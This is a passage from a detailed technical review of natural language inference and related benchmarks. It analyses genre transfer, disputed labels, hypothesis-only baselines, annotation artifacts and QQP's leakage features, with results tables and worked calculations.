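| Face-to-face talk | 71.2 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 89.5 |
| Fundraising letters | 74.7 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 90.1 |
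| Oxford University Press | 71.7 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 88.1 |
| *Verbatim* | 71.9 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 87.3 |

ESIM scores between 71.2% and 74.8% on the nine genres other than *Slate*. Scores on nine equally hard genres would typically span about 3 points by chance, so the order of these nine means little. The BiLSTM's scores on all ten genres span only 2.1 points, which is less than chance alone would usually produce.

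Which genres are hard also depends on the model. ESIM and CBOW score lowest on *Slate*, but it is the BiLSTM's second-best genre. CBOW scores highest on fundraising letters, the BiLSTM's worst genre.

### Training on one genre and testing on another

Williams and colleagues also trained a separate CBOW model on each of the five training genres, and another on a sample of SNLI of about the same size. The model trained on a given genre did best on that genre. The SNLI model, which was trained on captions, did worse on every genre than any of the other five models.

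Training on one genre helped with similar genres. The model trained on telephone conversations scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, the highest of any model and nearly a point above its own score on telephone conversations. The model trained on *Slate* had the highest scores on the 9/11 report (55.6%) and *Verbatim* (57.2%). Williams and colleagues suggest that *Slate*'s wide range of topics makes it hard to do well on, but also forces a model trained on it to be broadly capable.

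Shared writing prompts could explain some of this. Workers saw the same prompt for telephone and face-to-face conversation, and the same one for *Slate* and *Verbatim*, so a model could have learned writing habits that the prompt encouraged in one genre and applied them to the other. The 9/11 report had its own prompt, so shared prompts can't explain its result.

Models trained on all five genres scored about the same on genres they had trained on as on genres they had not. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. In the competition that Nangia and colleagues describe, five teams entered systems, and each system's scores on the two sets differed by at most one point. The best entry scored 74.9% on both. With 7,500 items behind each score, even a one-point difference is within the margin of error. Nangia and colleagues conclude that the systems had learned "reasonably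 domain-independent" representations of meaning.

That is one explanation, but reliance on surface cues would give the same result if the cues were similar in all ten genres. They probably were, since the same 387 workers produced the whole corpus by one procedure. The mismatched set may also be slightly easier, which could hide a small loss from the change of genre. Annotators agreed with its gold labels a little more often (89.0% against 88.4%, averaging the genres in the table).

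Williams and colleagues expected the gap between scores on genres seen and not seen in training to grow as models learned to fit the training genres more closely. BERT later scored 86.7% on MultiNLI's seen genres and 85.9% on its unseen ones, a gap of 0.8 points that is still within the margin of error.

### Transfer between NLI datasets

Accuracy drops much more when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MNLI. When Williams and colleagues mixed some of SNLI into the MNLI training data, its SNLI score rose to 79.7%.

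Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, studied this more systematically with six models and a third dataset, SICK, which has about 10,000 pairs built automatically from photo captions and video descriptions. The table gives results for ESIM and BERT.

| Test set | Training set | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 |
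| SNLI | MNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MNLI (matched) | MNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| MNLI (matched) | SNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SICK | SNLI | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| SICK | MNLI | 47.9 | 55.0 |

ESIM trained on MNLI scored 66.4% on SNLI, almost 6 points higher than Williams and colleagues got with the same model and datasets, so the details of training also matter.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared each model's score on the dataset it was trained on with its score on another dataset, and found an average loss of 24.9 points. BERT loses only 3.6 points when trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI (84.0 to 80.4), but 14.9 when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI (90.4 to 75.5). They take the difference as a sign that training on several genres helps.

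This comparison changes the test set as well as the training data, and SNLI is the easier test. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. On SNLI, BERT scores 10.0 points lower when trained on MNLI than when trained on SNLI. On MNLI, it scores 8.5 points lower when trained on SNLI than when trained on MNLI. The model trained on many genres therefore has the slightly larger drop, and the same is true of the other five models. These results are poor evidence that a mix of genres makes a model transfer better.

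BERT trained on SNLI did far worse on SICK than on MNLI, even though SNLI and SICK both consist of descriptions of visual scenes and MNLI's genres are quite different. This suggests that genre is not the main obstacle. SNLI and SICK also differ in how they were made and in what counts as a contradiction. In one SICK pair, a child is running over fallen leaves in the first sentence and lying on a leaf-covered road in the second. BERT answered "contradiction", which is right if both sentences describe the same child at the same moment, as SNLI's annotators assume, but the SICK label is "neutral". An error like this shows that BERT learned SNLI's convention, and is little evidence that it misunderstood the sentences.

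SNLI and MNLI define their labels the same way, so something else must explain why scores drop when a model trained on one is tested on the other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ask whether the two datasets have different annotation artifacts. This is plausible because different words predict the labels in each dataset, but the transfer scores alone can't separate the effect of artifacts from that of the change in genre.

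### Unseen publications in CoLA

CoLA's test set is split by publication. The "in-domain" sentences come from the 17 publications that also supply the training data, and the "out-of-domain" sentences come from the other six. Warstadt and colleagues' best model had a Matthews correlation of 0.341 in-domain and 0.281 out-of-domain. Three other models of the same design, also trained on CoLA's labels, did worse out-of-domain too. A CBOW baseline did slightly better out-of-domain, but it scored close to chance on both sets (0.063 in-domain and 0.096 out-of-domain). QQP has no comparable split because all its questions come from one website.

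The most likely explanation for the trained models' lower scores on unseen publications is that they had adapted to the particular publications and constructions in their training data. Two comparisons suggest that the unseen publications are not simply harder. A language model that had learned from general English text, and used CoLA only to set a threshold for calling a sentence acceptable, scored nearly the same on both groups (0.253 and 0.238). The five doctoral students' average correlation was higher for the unseen publications (0.738) than for the others (0.644), though they judged only 100 sentences from each.

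The size of the gap depends on which publications are held out. Warstadt and colleagues made five more splits by holding out publications at random, and averaged 20 training runs for each. In this experiment, the gap was 0.125 on CoLA's official split and ranged from −0.024 to 0.162 on the new ones. The negative gap means the models did slightly better on the unseen publications. A single out-of-domain score therefore reflects a few particular books and articles, and might not hold for others.

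### Unseen genres in ESNLIR

*ESNLIR* (Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique, 2025) presents a Spanish dataset of more than seven million sentence pairs in eight genres. A program found sentences that begin with a linking phrase, paired each with the text before it and used the phrase to set the label, so nobody wrote hypotheses for the dataset. For example, "sin embargo" ("however") gives the label "contrasting", and "por lo tanto" ("therefore") gives "reasoning". The other two labels are entailment and neutral.

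They held two genres out of the training data. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, had the following accuracies, where guessing would give 25%.

| Genre | Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases | 0 | 73.5 |
| Legal documents | 253,592 | 72.7 |
| Books | 3,021,904 | 68.4 |
| Web and encyclopedia articles | 254,756 | 67.9 |
| Theses | 269,536 | 67.4 |
| News | 877,096 | 67.1 |
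| Web comments | 100,956 | 64.7 |
| Talks | 0 | 59.7 |

Of the two unseen genres, clinical cases scored highest of all genres and legal documents lowest, so whether a genre was in the training data is a poor guide to its score. The 13.8-point gap is too large to be chance. But there are only 196 clinical test pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so clinical cases may not be easier than legal documents. Clinical cases were also not entirely new to the model, because its training data included medical theses.

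Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that informal language is harder because it follows looser rules. Their results for single sources fit this, and show how much a source's score can differ from its genre's average. The model scored 57.9% on Reddit posts, well below the 64.7% for web comments as a whole. On a small set of interviews that they count as legal text, it scored 51.5%. However, neither source was in the training data, so the low scores could be due to informality, unfamiliarity or both.

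Label quality is another possible cause. Rodríguez and colleagues asked 27 students to label 2,000 of the pairs, and the majority agreed with the automatic label for only 974. On those 974 pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 71.9% on web comments and fell from 72.7% to 66.7% on legal documents. The researchers think legal text needs expert annotators. But about 70 pairs remained in each of these genres, which gives a margin of error of around 11 points, so both changes could be due to chance.

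### Language models on scientific text

Published scores by MNLI genre for recent language models are hard to find. The closest substitute is a breakdown by scientific subject. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) covers psychology, engineering and public health. The researchers used linking phrases to collect sentence pairs from papers in these subjects, with the same four labels as ESNLIR. Three annotators with a background in the subject then checked each pair, and the researchers kept only those where a majority confirmed the automatic label. The annotators confirmed 86% of the pairs, compared with the 49% that the students confirmed in ESNLIR.

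The test set has 800 pairs per subject. Scores are F1 averaged over the four labels, on a scale of 0 to 100. BERT and SciBERT were trained on computer-science papers, while the other two models were given either a question alone or a question with four worked examples.

| Model | Psychology | Engineering | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.2 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| SciBERT | 79.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
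| GPT-4o, no examples | 52.4 | 50.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 63.6 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | 54.3 | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, four examples | 63.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |

Sentence length and word overlap are nearly the same in the three subjects, so they are unlikely to cause the differences. No subject is hardest for every model. Engineering is BERT's best subject and SciBERT's worst. According to Shaik and colleagues, these two models differ only in their pretraining data, which was general text for BERT and scientific papers for SciBERT. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 6.9 points higher on engineering than on public health without examples in the prompt, but the difference disappeared with four examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do, but there is no obvious reason why a breakdown by subject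 would depend less on the model and the evaluation prompt now.

The change of subject itself had little effect on scores. RoBERTa's score fell by 0.7 to 2.8 points between computer science and the new subjects, while SciBERT's rose by about a point in two of three cases. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a similar drop of about 2% for RoBERTa between subfields of computer science. As with MNLI's matched and mismatched sets, the drop is small when the subject or genre changes but the items are made in the same way.

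### Accuracy by length in MNLI

ESIM was right on 76% of the pairs that Williams and colleagues tagged as longer than 20 words, compared with 72% of all pairs, even though longer sentences ought to be harder. The BiLSTM scored 67% on the long pairs and CBOW scored 65%, the same as on all pairs.

Williams and colleagues find this unsurprising, because ESIM compares the two sentences word by word, while the other models compress each sentence into one vector. But 42% of the long items are entailments, compared with about 35% of all items, and this could help ESIM in two ways.

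- **Entailments may be easier for it.** If ESIM were 10 points more accurate on entailments than on other pairs at any length, the extra 7% of entailments would add only 0.7 points. This can't explain much of the gain.
- **It may use length as a cue.** Suppose ESIM knows the answer to 58% of all items and guesses the rest, with a third of its guesses right. This gives its overall score of 72%. If it knows just as many of the long items but always guesses "entailment" on the others, 42% of those guesses will be right, and its score will be about 76%.

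The second possibility could therefore account for the whole gain. But the BiLSTM and CBOW could have learned the same cue, yet they gained nothing, which counts against this explanation. Breaking scores down by length within each label would help test it. If ESIM uses length as a cue, it should do better on long entailments but worse on long neutral pairs and contradictions. If it instead handles long sentences well, it should do well on long pairs with any of the three labels.

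The result also depends on what counts as long. Nangia and colleagues hand-tagged 1,000 development pairs and marked 20% of them as long, so their tag must be looser and probably includes long premises. The BiLSTM was right on only 50% of the long matched pairs and 55% of the long mismatched ones, while three of the competition entries scored 67% to 75%. Each figure is based on roughly 100 pairs and has a margin of about 10 points. The BiLSTM still seems to have had trouble with these sentences, even though it scored 67% under the stricter tag.

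### What else changes with the genre

Genres can differ in length, topic, writing prompt and label quality, so a score gap between two genres rarely reflects genre alone. Details of a dataset sometimes rule out one of these explanations. ESIM's gap between government text and *Slate* can't come from the writing prompt, because workers saw the same one for both. Premise length is also an unlikely explanation, since ESIM did well on both fiction, which has the shortest premises, and government text, which has some of the longest. Label quality seems unlikely too, because annotators agreed least about *Slate* but hardly more about government text, ESIM's best genre. The remaining explanations are *Slate*'s variety of topics, which Williams and colleagues suggest, and factors that nobody has measured.

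Fiction, letters and the 9/11 report each had their own writing prompt, so no analysis of the existing data can separate the effect of genre from the effect of the prompt. Comparing only items with the same label and similar length would remove those two differences, but topic and prompt would still differ. To isolate genre, researchers would need the same workers to write new items under the same prompt, using texts that cover the same topics in different genres.

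Genre can also change how reliable a surface cue is. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which presents a Burmese NLI dataset, gives the example of a telephone premise in which the speaker repeats "I'm not". One model answered "contradiction", apparently because of the repeated negative. A second model, which received a genre marker along with the text, correctly answered "entailment". People often repeat "no" or "not" in conversation without adding to the meaning, so a cue that works in written text can mislead there. This single example was chosen to illustrate the benefit of knowing the genre and doesn't show how often it helps.

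### Disputed labels and the ceiling on scores

Some of a model's errors may be faults in the labels. In MNLI, individual annotators' labels match the gold label 88.7% of the time, from 87.1% for *Slate* to 90.1% for letters and the 9/11 report. These figures are slightly high because each annotator's vote helps decide the gold label. A model that always picked the most popular label would still beat the average annotator, so the figures are not a strict ceiling on model scores. Disputed labels could explain only part of ESIM's errors when it scored 72%, but they matter much more for models that score around 90%.

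The ceiling for CoLA seems to be lower. On a sample of 200 sentences, the majority vote of the five doctoral students differed from 13% of the published labels (or 11%, calculated from the separate figures for the two halves of the sample). Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of the disagreement to errors in scanning the original publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. The students agreed much more with each other than with the published labels, matching their own majority 93% of the time. A model that scores well above 87% on CoLA may therefore have learned something about linguists' published judgments that these students don't share.

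The best evidence for MNLI comes from ChaosNLI. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 items from the matched development set, choosing only items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. To screen out careless workers, they used an entry test, which about 40% failed, and included items with known answers.

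The new majority differed from the old label for 31.8% of these items. In one of them, a character sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The official label is neutral, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. The changed labels make up 5.1% of the matched development set, so a model that always gave the answer most readers prefer would score about 95% on it. It might score lower, because nobody relabelled the items on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed.

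Other items have no clear answer. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference (2022)* examines 450 ChaosNLI items and counts an item as having a single correct label if at least 80% of annotators chose that label. Some items pass, but many others have clearly divided votes. Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted their SNLI and MNLI items by how much people agreed, and found that BERT and similar models were about 90% accurate where agreement was highest and about 50% accurate where it was lowest.

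Models trained on a dataset can also learn its disputed labels. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, matched 67.4% of the old labels in the MNLI part of ChaosNLI but only 63.5% of the new ones. On a sample of 200 items, the majority vote of a separate group of workers matched 66% of the old labels and 86% of the new ones. RoBERTa therefore scores about as well as people on the old labels but more than 20 points below them on the new ones.

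Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, behaved more like the human annotators. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues tested it with a few examples in the prompt instead of training it on the datasets. Its accuracy on the same MNLI items rose from 64.0% with the old labels to 69.7% with the new ones. A plausible reason is that it had less opportunity than RoBERTa to learn the original annotators' habits. However, the accuracy of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model from Mistral that was also prompted with examples, fell from 54.0% to 51.5%.

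Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong, and judged all of them at least somewhat ambiguous. In one, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators. In another, the model and 66 of the 100 annotators chose entailment, but the official label is neutral.

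This suggests that the model's remaining errors on MNLI are a poor measure of what it fails to understand. But the examples Madaan and colleagues print all come from ChaosNLI, which contains only items the original annotators had disputed. If the rest of the 40 do too, we should expect some ambiguity. It is also easy to find ambiguity in an item when you already know a strong model got it wrong. In one of their examples, the model's answer of "contradiction" was marked correct, although more annotators chose entailment (48) than contradiction (40). Reading the 40 errors alongside 40 items the model got right, without knowing which were which, would show whether the errors are more ambiguous.

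## Tests that hide part of the input

Hiding one of the two sentences can test whether a model needed both to reach its answers, which breaking a score down by genre or length can't show. The usual test in NLI is a hypothesis-only baseline, for which researchers delete the premises from the training and test items, train a new classifier on the hypotheses alone, and measure its accuracy. They rarely hide the hypothesis instead, because the premises in SNLI and MNLI contain almost no information about the label.

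If a label depended only on how the two sentences relate, the baseline would do no better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues built this baseline with fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by the words and two-word phrases it contains.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
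| MNLI mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

They describe this as classifying two thirds of SNLI, and more than half of MNLI, by means of annotation artifacts. That is a little too strong, because about a third of the answers would be right anyway. Suppose the classifier knows the label for a share $g$ of the items and does only as well as the commonest label, $c$, on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = g + (1-g)c$, which gives

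$$g = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

For SNLI, this is (67.0 − 34.3)/65.7, or about 50%, and for matched MNLI it is about 29%. So a program this simple can infer the label from the hypothesis alone for roughly half of SNLI and more than a quarter of MNLI.

The classifier scores almost as high on mismatched MNLI as on matched MNLI, although it was not trained on any text from the mismatched set's five genres. The cues must therefore be much the same in all ten genres, which supports the suspicion that surface cues could explain a model's equal scores on the two sets.

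Stronger classifiers can predict the labels more accurately from the same hypotheses. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, 2023) trained twelve newer models on MNLI's hypotheses alone, and the best, a version of Google's T5, reached 61.7% accuracy. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how accurately the labels can be predicted without the premises.

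### Ten datasets without their premises

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a BiLSTM, a classifier that takes word order into account. The MNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
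|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about people and things in an event | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Programs that generate likely facts | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
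| SICK | Rules applied to captions | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | Premises with the pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. As a percentage of the score from guessing, the gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote for the purpose, as expected if the cues come from the workers' habits. In percentage points, though, the gain was slightly larger on SPR than on MNLI. On the other four datasets, the classifier gave every item the same label.

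Poliak and colleagues suggest that MNLI's mix of genres may explain its lower score, though they add that more genres may not be enough. Comparing MNLI with SNLI can't show whether genre is the cause, because MNLI also used different writing prompts and its premises are not photo captions, so workers could not deny every activity by writing that somebody was asleep.

A high score can also come from things other than the writers' habits. In FN+, a program made hypotheses by swapping one word, so that "That is the way the system works" might become "That is the road the system works". Unsuitable swaps often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier seems to have used grammaticality as a clue to the label. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

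In SPR, by contrast, hypotheses state, for example, that someone or something in an event was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted this statement for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign". It didn't need the premise because whether either is sentient doesn't depend on the event. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge is part of understanding language, but argue that these items are poor tests of inference because inference should depend on both sentences.

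Hiding the premise hides even less in DPR. One premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypothesis is the same sentence with "dogs" in place of "they". The BiLSTM scored at chance, but a model that had learned facts such as why people keep dogs could do well on DPR's hypotheses without using any artifact.

Scores on partial input have become harder to interpret with newer models. In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline shows a model the answer choices without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, which has ten choices per question, with both the question and its image hidden. But *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models which reason before answering sometimes work out the missing question from the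 choices and then solve it. It concludes that accuracy on the choices alone can't establish that a dataset is flawed.

*BenchMarker* (2026) turns this into a check on single items. Three language models each answer from the choices alone and guess the question. The check flags the item only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. The check would be hard to use on NLI, where the models would have to guess the premise. Countless premises would make "Nobody is outside" a contradiction, so a model could hardly ever guess the right one, and the check would flag nearly every item that the majority got right.

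### Easy and hard items

A hypothesis-only baseline is a separate model, so its score can't show how much an ordinary NLI model relies on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues tried to measure this by splitting each test set in two. They called an item "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" if it had not. They then tested three NLI models trained on both sentences.

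| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI matched easy | MNLI matched hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

A model's overall score is the average of its easy and hard scores, weighted by the size of each part. The easy part is 53.9% of matched MNLI, since that was fastText's accuracy. For DIIN, the best of the three models, this gives

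$$0.539 \times 87.6 + 0.461 \times 64.1 = 47.2 + 29.6 = 76.8$$

which is close to the 77.0% that Gururangan and colleagues report for the full set. They say that easy items account for the bulk of the models' success. This is true of DIIN, with 47.2 of its 76.8 points, or 61%. But easy items are also 54% of the test, so most of that "bulk" is simply the size of the easy part.

They also infer that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap of 23.5 points suggests some reliance, but the way they chose the hard items exaggerates it. Hard items still contain cues, but those cues led fastText to the wrong label. A model that follows the same cues will therefore get every hard item wrong, while blind guessing would get a third of them right.

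A simple model of DIIN's behaviour shows how much this matters. Suppose that it works out the label from both sentences for a share $k$ of the items, follows fastText's cues for a share $s$, and guesses the rest with a third of its guesses right. Then

$$\text{easy: } k + s + \frac{1-k-s}{3} = 0.876 \qquad \text{hard: } k + \frac{1-k-s}{3} = 0.641$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $s$ = 23.5%, so $k$ is about 58%. If DIIN had guessed wherever it followed the cues, it would have scored about 72% on the whole set. On these assumptions, the cues added about 5 points to its score of 77%, and 72% is a fairer estimate of its score without them than the 64.1% it scored on hard items.

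Even the 5 points may be too many, because the calculation assumes that easy and hard items are otherwise equally difficult, which is probably false. For example, the word "sleeping" makes a hypothesis easy to label without the premise, but the hypothesis is also an obvious contradiction to anyone who has read that the person is running. Wrong labels also lower scores on the hard items. If an entailed hypothesis is mislabeled "neutral", fastText will tend to predict "entailment", so the item will count as hard, and a model that correctly answers "entailment" will be marked wrong. On the other hand, DIIN may use cues that fastText missed, and the calculation counts the resulting correct answers as understanding.

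Results for a later model support the view that hard items are harder in themselves. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested models on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI items. RoBERTa, trained on NLI data, scored 98.9% on the easy items and 83.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, used without such training, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. GPT-4o had far less opportunity to learn SNLI's cues, although its training data may have included the dataset from the web, but it still scored 10.7 points lower on the hard items, compared with 15.8 points lower for RoBERTa. GPT-4o did worst on neutral items, with 94.3% accuracy on the easy ones and 74.3% on the hard ones. Neutral items are also often the ones on which people disagree.

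Hard items can have cues of their own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you remove the contradictions that contain "no", the word is left mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. They also warn against dropping easy items from the training data, because a model needs to learn that a dog is an animal even if "animal" gives the label away. They would prefer to balance the cues across the labels.

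Ignatev and colleagues suspect that word overlap is another cue in the hard set. For each premise, they ranked the hypotheses by how many words and phrases each shared with it, then labelled the one with the most overlap entailment and the one with the least contradiction. These labels were right for 44.6% of the hard items and 39.1% of the easy ones. With samples of this size, the 5.5-point difference could be due to chance, but 44.6% is clearly better than guessing, so the hard set still contains surface cues.

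### Predicting QQP's labels without reading the questions

QQP allows an even more drastic test, in which the classifier reads neither question. Zhang and colleagues replaced each question with a number and kept three counts for each pair, which they called "leakage features": how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions are paired with both. The test set had equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates.

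| What the classifier uses | Accuracy on QQP |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same label) | 50.0 |
| Occurrences of the first question | 65.9 |
| Occurrences of the second question | 69.8 |
| Shared partners | 79.7 |
| All three counts | 79.6 |
| Word overlap, length and similar features | 68.2 |
| The full text, with an LSTM | 82.6 |

The number of shared partners alone does as well as all three counts together. It beats a classifier that compares the words of the two questions by more than 11 points and comes within 3 points of an LSTM, a neural network that is given the full text of both.

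The likely cause is how Quora assembled the pairs. Two questions picked at random are almost never duplicates, so a usable dataset needs a way to find possible duplicates. Quora's first method found too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, such as pairs of related questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these additions brought in many questions that occur only once or twice. A pair tends to be a duplicate if both questions occur often in the dataset, but not if one is common and the other rare.

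The same history would explain the shared partners. Suppose three people ask, in different words, how to lose weight. If the dataset pairs each question with the other two, any two of them share the third as a partner. A related question about running shoes, added to make one non-duplicate pair, has only one partner.

The counts don't help predict labels in MNLI. Using them gave 32.1% accuracy on the matched set and 31.1% on the mismatched set, below the 35.6% and 36.5% from always choosing the most common label. This is expected when every premise appears with all three labels and workers write a new hypothesis each time. The counts gave a small advantage in SNLI (36.6% against 33.7%) because some workers reused hypotheses, and the ones that recur most are more often entailments.

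A model that takes the question text as input isn't given these counts, but it may learn the pattern indirectly. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself, so that every pair was a duplicate. The model still gave lower duplicate scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset. Presumably it had learned what these questions tend to be about, or had memorized some of them from non-duplicate pairs.

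Elazar and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether one question repeats the other. Models that saw only one question of each pair were right up to 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for always guessing the most common label. In principle, seeing only one question should not help with this task.

To correct for the leakage, Zhang and colleagues give each pair a weight. They imagine a neutral pool of pairs in which the counts have no connection with the label. For each pair that Quora considered, it was looking for either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and it kept the pair only if that was what it found. Let $l$ stand for a pair's three counts, $Y$ for its label (1 for a duplicate) and $S$ for what Quora was looking for. If $\hat{P}$ is a probability in the actual dataset and $P$ one in the neutral pool, then

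$$P(S{=}1 \mid l) = \frac{P(Y{=}0)\,\hat{P}(Y{=}1 \mid l)}{P(Y{=}0)\,\hat{P}(Y{=}1 \mid l) + P(Y{=}1)\,\hat{P}(Y{=}0 \mid l)}$$

A pair with label $y$ has weight $1/P(S{=}y \mid l)$, so it counts for more if Quora was unlikely to be looking for that label.

Take a pair whose counts are high, and suppose that 90% of pairs with the same counts are duplicates. If 37% of the neutral pool are duplicates, as in QQP's training data, then

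$$P(S{=}1 \mid l) = \frac{0.63 \times 0.9}{0.63 \times 0.9 + 0.37 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.567}{0.604} \approx 0.939$$

A duplicate pair with these counts gets a weight of 1/0.939, or 1.07, and a non-duplicate pair gets 1/0.061, or about 16.3. Among 100 such pairs, the 90 duplicates have a total weight of 96 and the 10 non-duplicates have 163. Duplicates therefore make up 37% of the weight, the same share as in the pool, and the counts no longer help to predict the label.

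Zhang and colleagues used the weights both to score models and to train a new one.

| Model | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| The three counts | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| LSTM trained normally | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| LSTM trained with weights | 82.9 | 80.1 |

The weights make the counts almost useless but lower the ordinary LSTM's score by only 5 points. So although the counts alone can get nearly 80% of the pairs right, most of the LSTM's success doesn't seem to depend on them. The weights also reverse the ranking of the two LSTMs.

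One reason for caution is that the weights range from 0.51 to 4,953, with an average of 1. If the heaviest pair were among the 10,000 in the test set, it alone could account for about a third of the weighted score. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't check their account of how Quora chose pairs.

They tested both LSTMs on other datasets, where QQP's pattern should not help. The LSTM trained with weights did better on MSRP, a collection of paraphrases from news (56.8% against 51.9%), and slightly better on SICK (66.1% against 65.0%). The MSRP result is weak support, because always answering "duplicate" would score about 66% there.

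### Cues that a baseline misses

A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made a version of SNLI in which every premise begins with the code word A, C or E, and every hypothesis with B, D or F. The two code words together determine the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
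|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a classifier that sees only one of the sentences. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by learning which label goes with each of the nine combinations of code words, without understanding the rest of the text.

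Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a real dataset, SNLI. When they added the last noun of the premise to the input of a BERT classifier that had seen only the hypothesis, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the items that the classifier had got wrong with the hypothesis alone, which would have counted as hard.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". From the hypothesis alone, BERT answered "entailment". With "camera" added, it correctly answered "contradiction", since the boy in the premise is smiling at the camera. Many SNLI captions describe people smiling at cameras, so the word is a good clue. But it doesn't settle whether a boy is crying, even if the association reflects real knowledge about photographs. A model that relies on it will be wrong when the premise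 describes a child crying in front of a camera.

A recent dataset, SEA-NLI, shows how a baseline can fail to find even a cue in the hypothesis. Chomphooyod and colleagues gave two versions of Google's Gemma 3 only the hypotheses. The models' F1 scores were between 21 and 29, compared with 77 to 88 when they had both sentences. Random guessing would score 33, so the researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

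But their own length rule, which also uses only the hypotheses, scored 54 on the hard set. Gemma seems to have missed the length cue, probably because the researchers appear to have prompted the models without training them on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so the models couldn't learn that its entailments tend to be long. A score below 33 doesn't mean much either. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of only 17, and a model that isn't shown the premise might well answer "neutral" most of the time.

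### Do models that see the premise use it?

A high baseline score shows that a model could do well without the premise, but not that models trained on both sentences ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare these models to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. A student without the relevant text must use the giveaways, but one who has the text may still learn to do the task properly.

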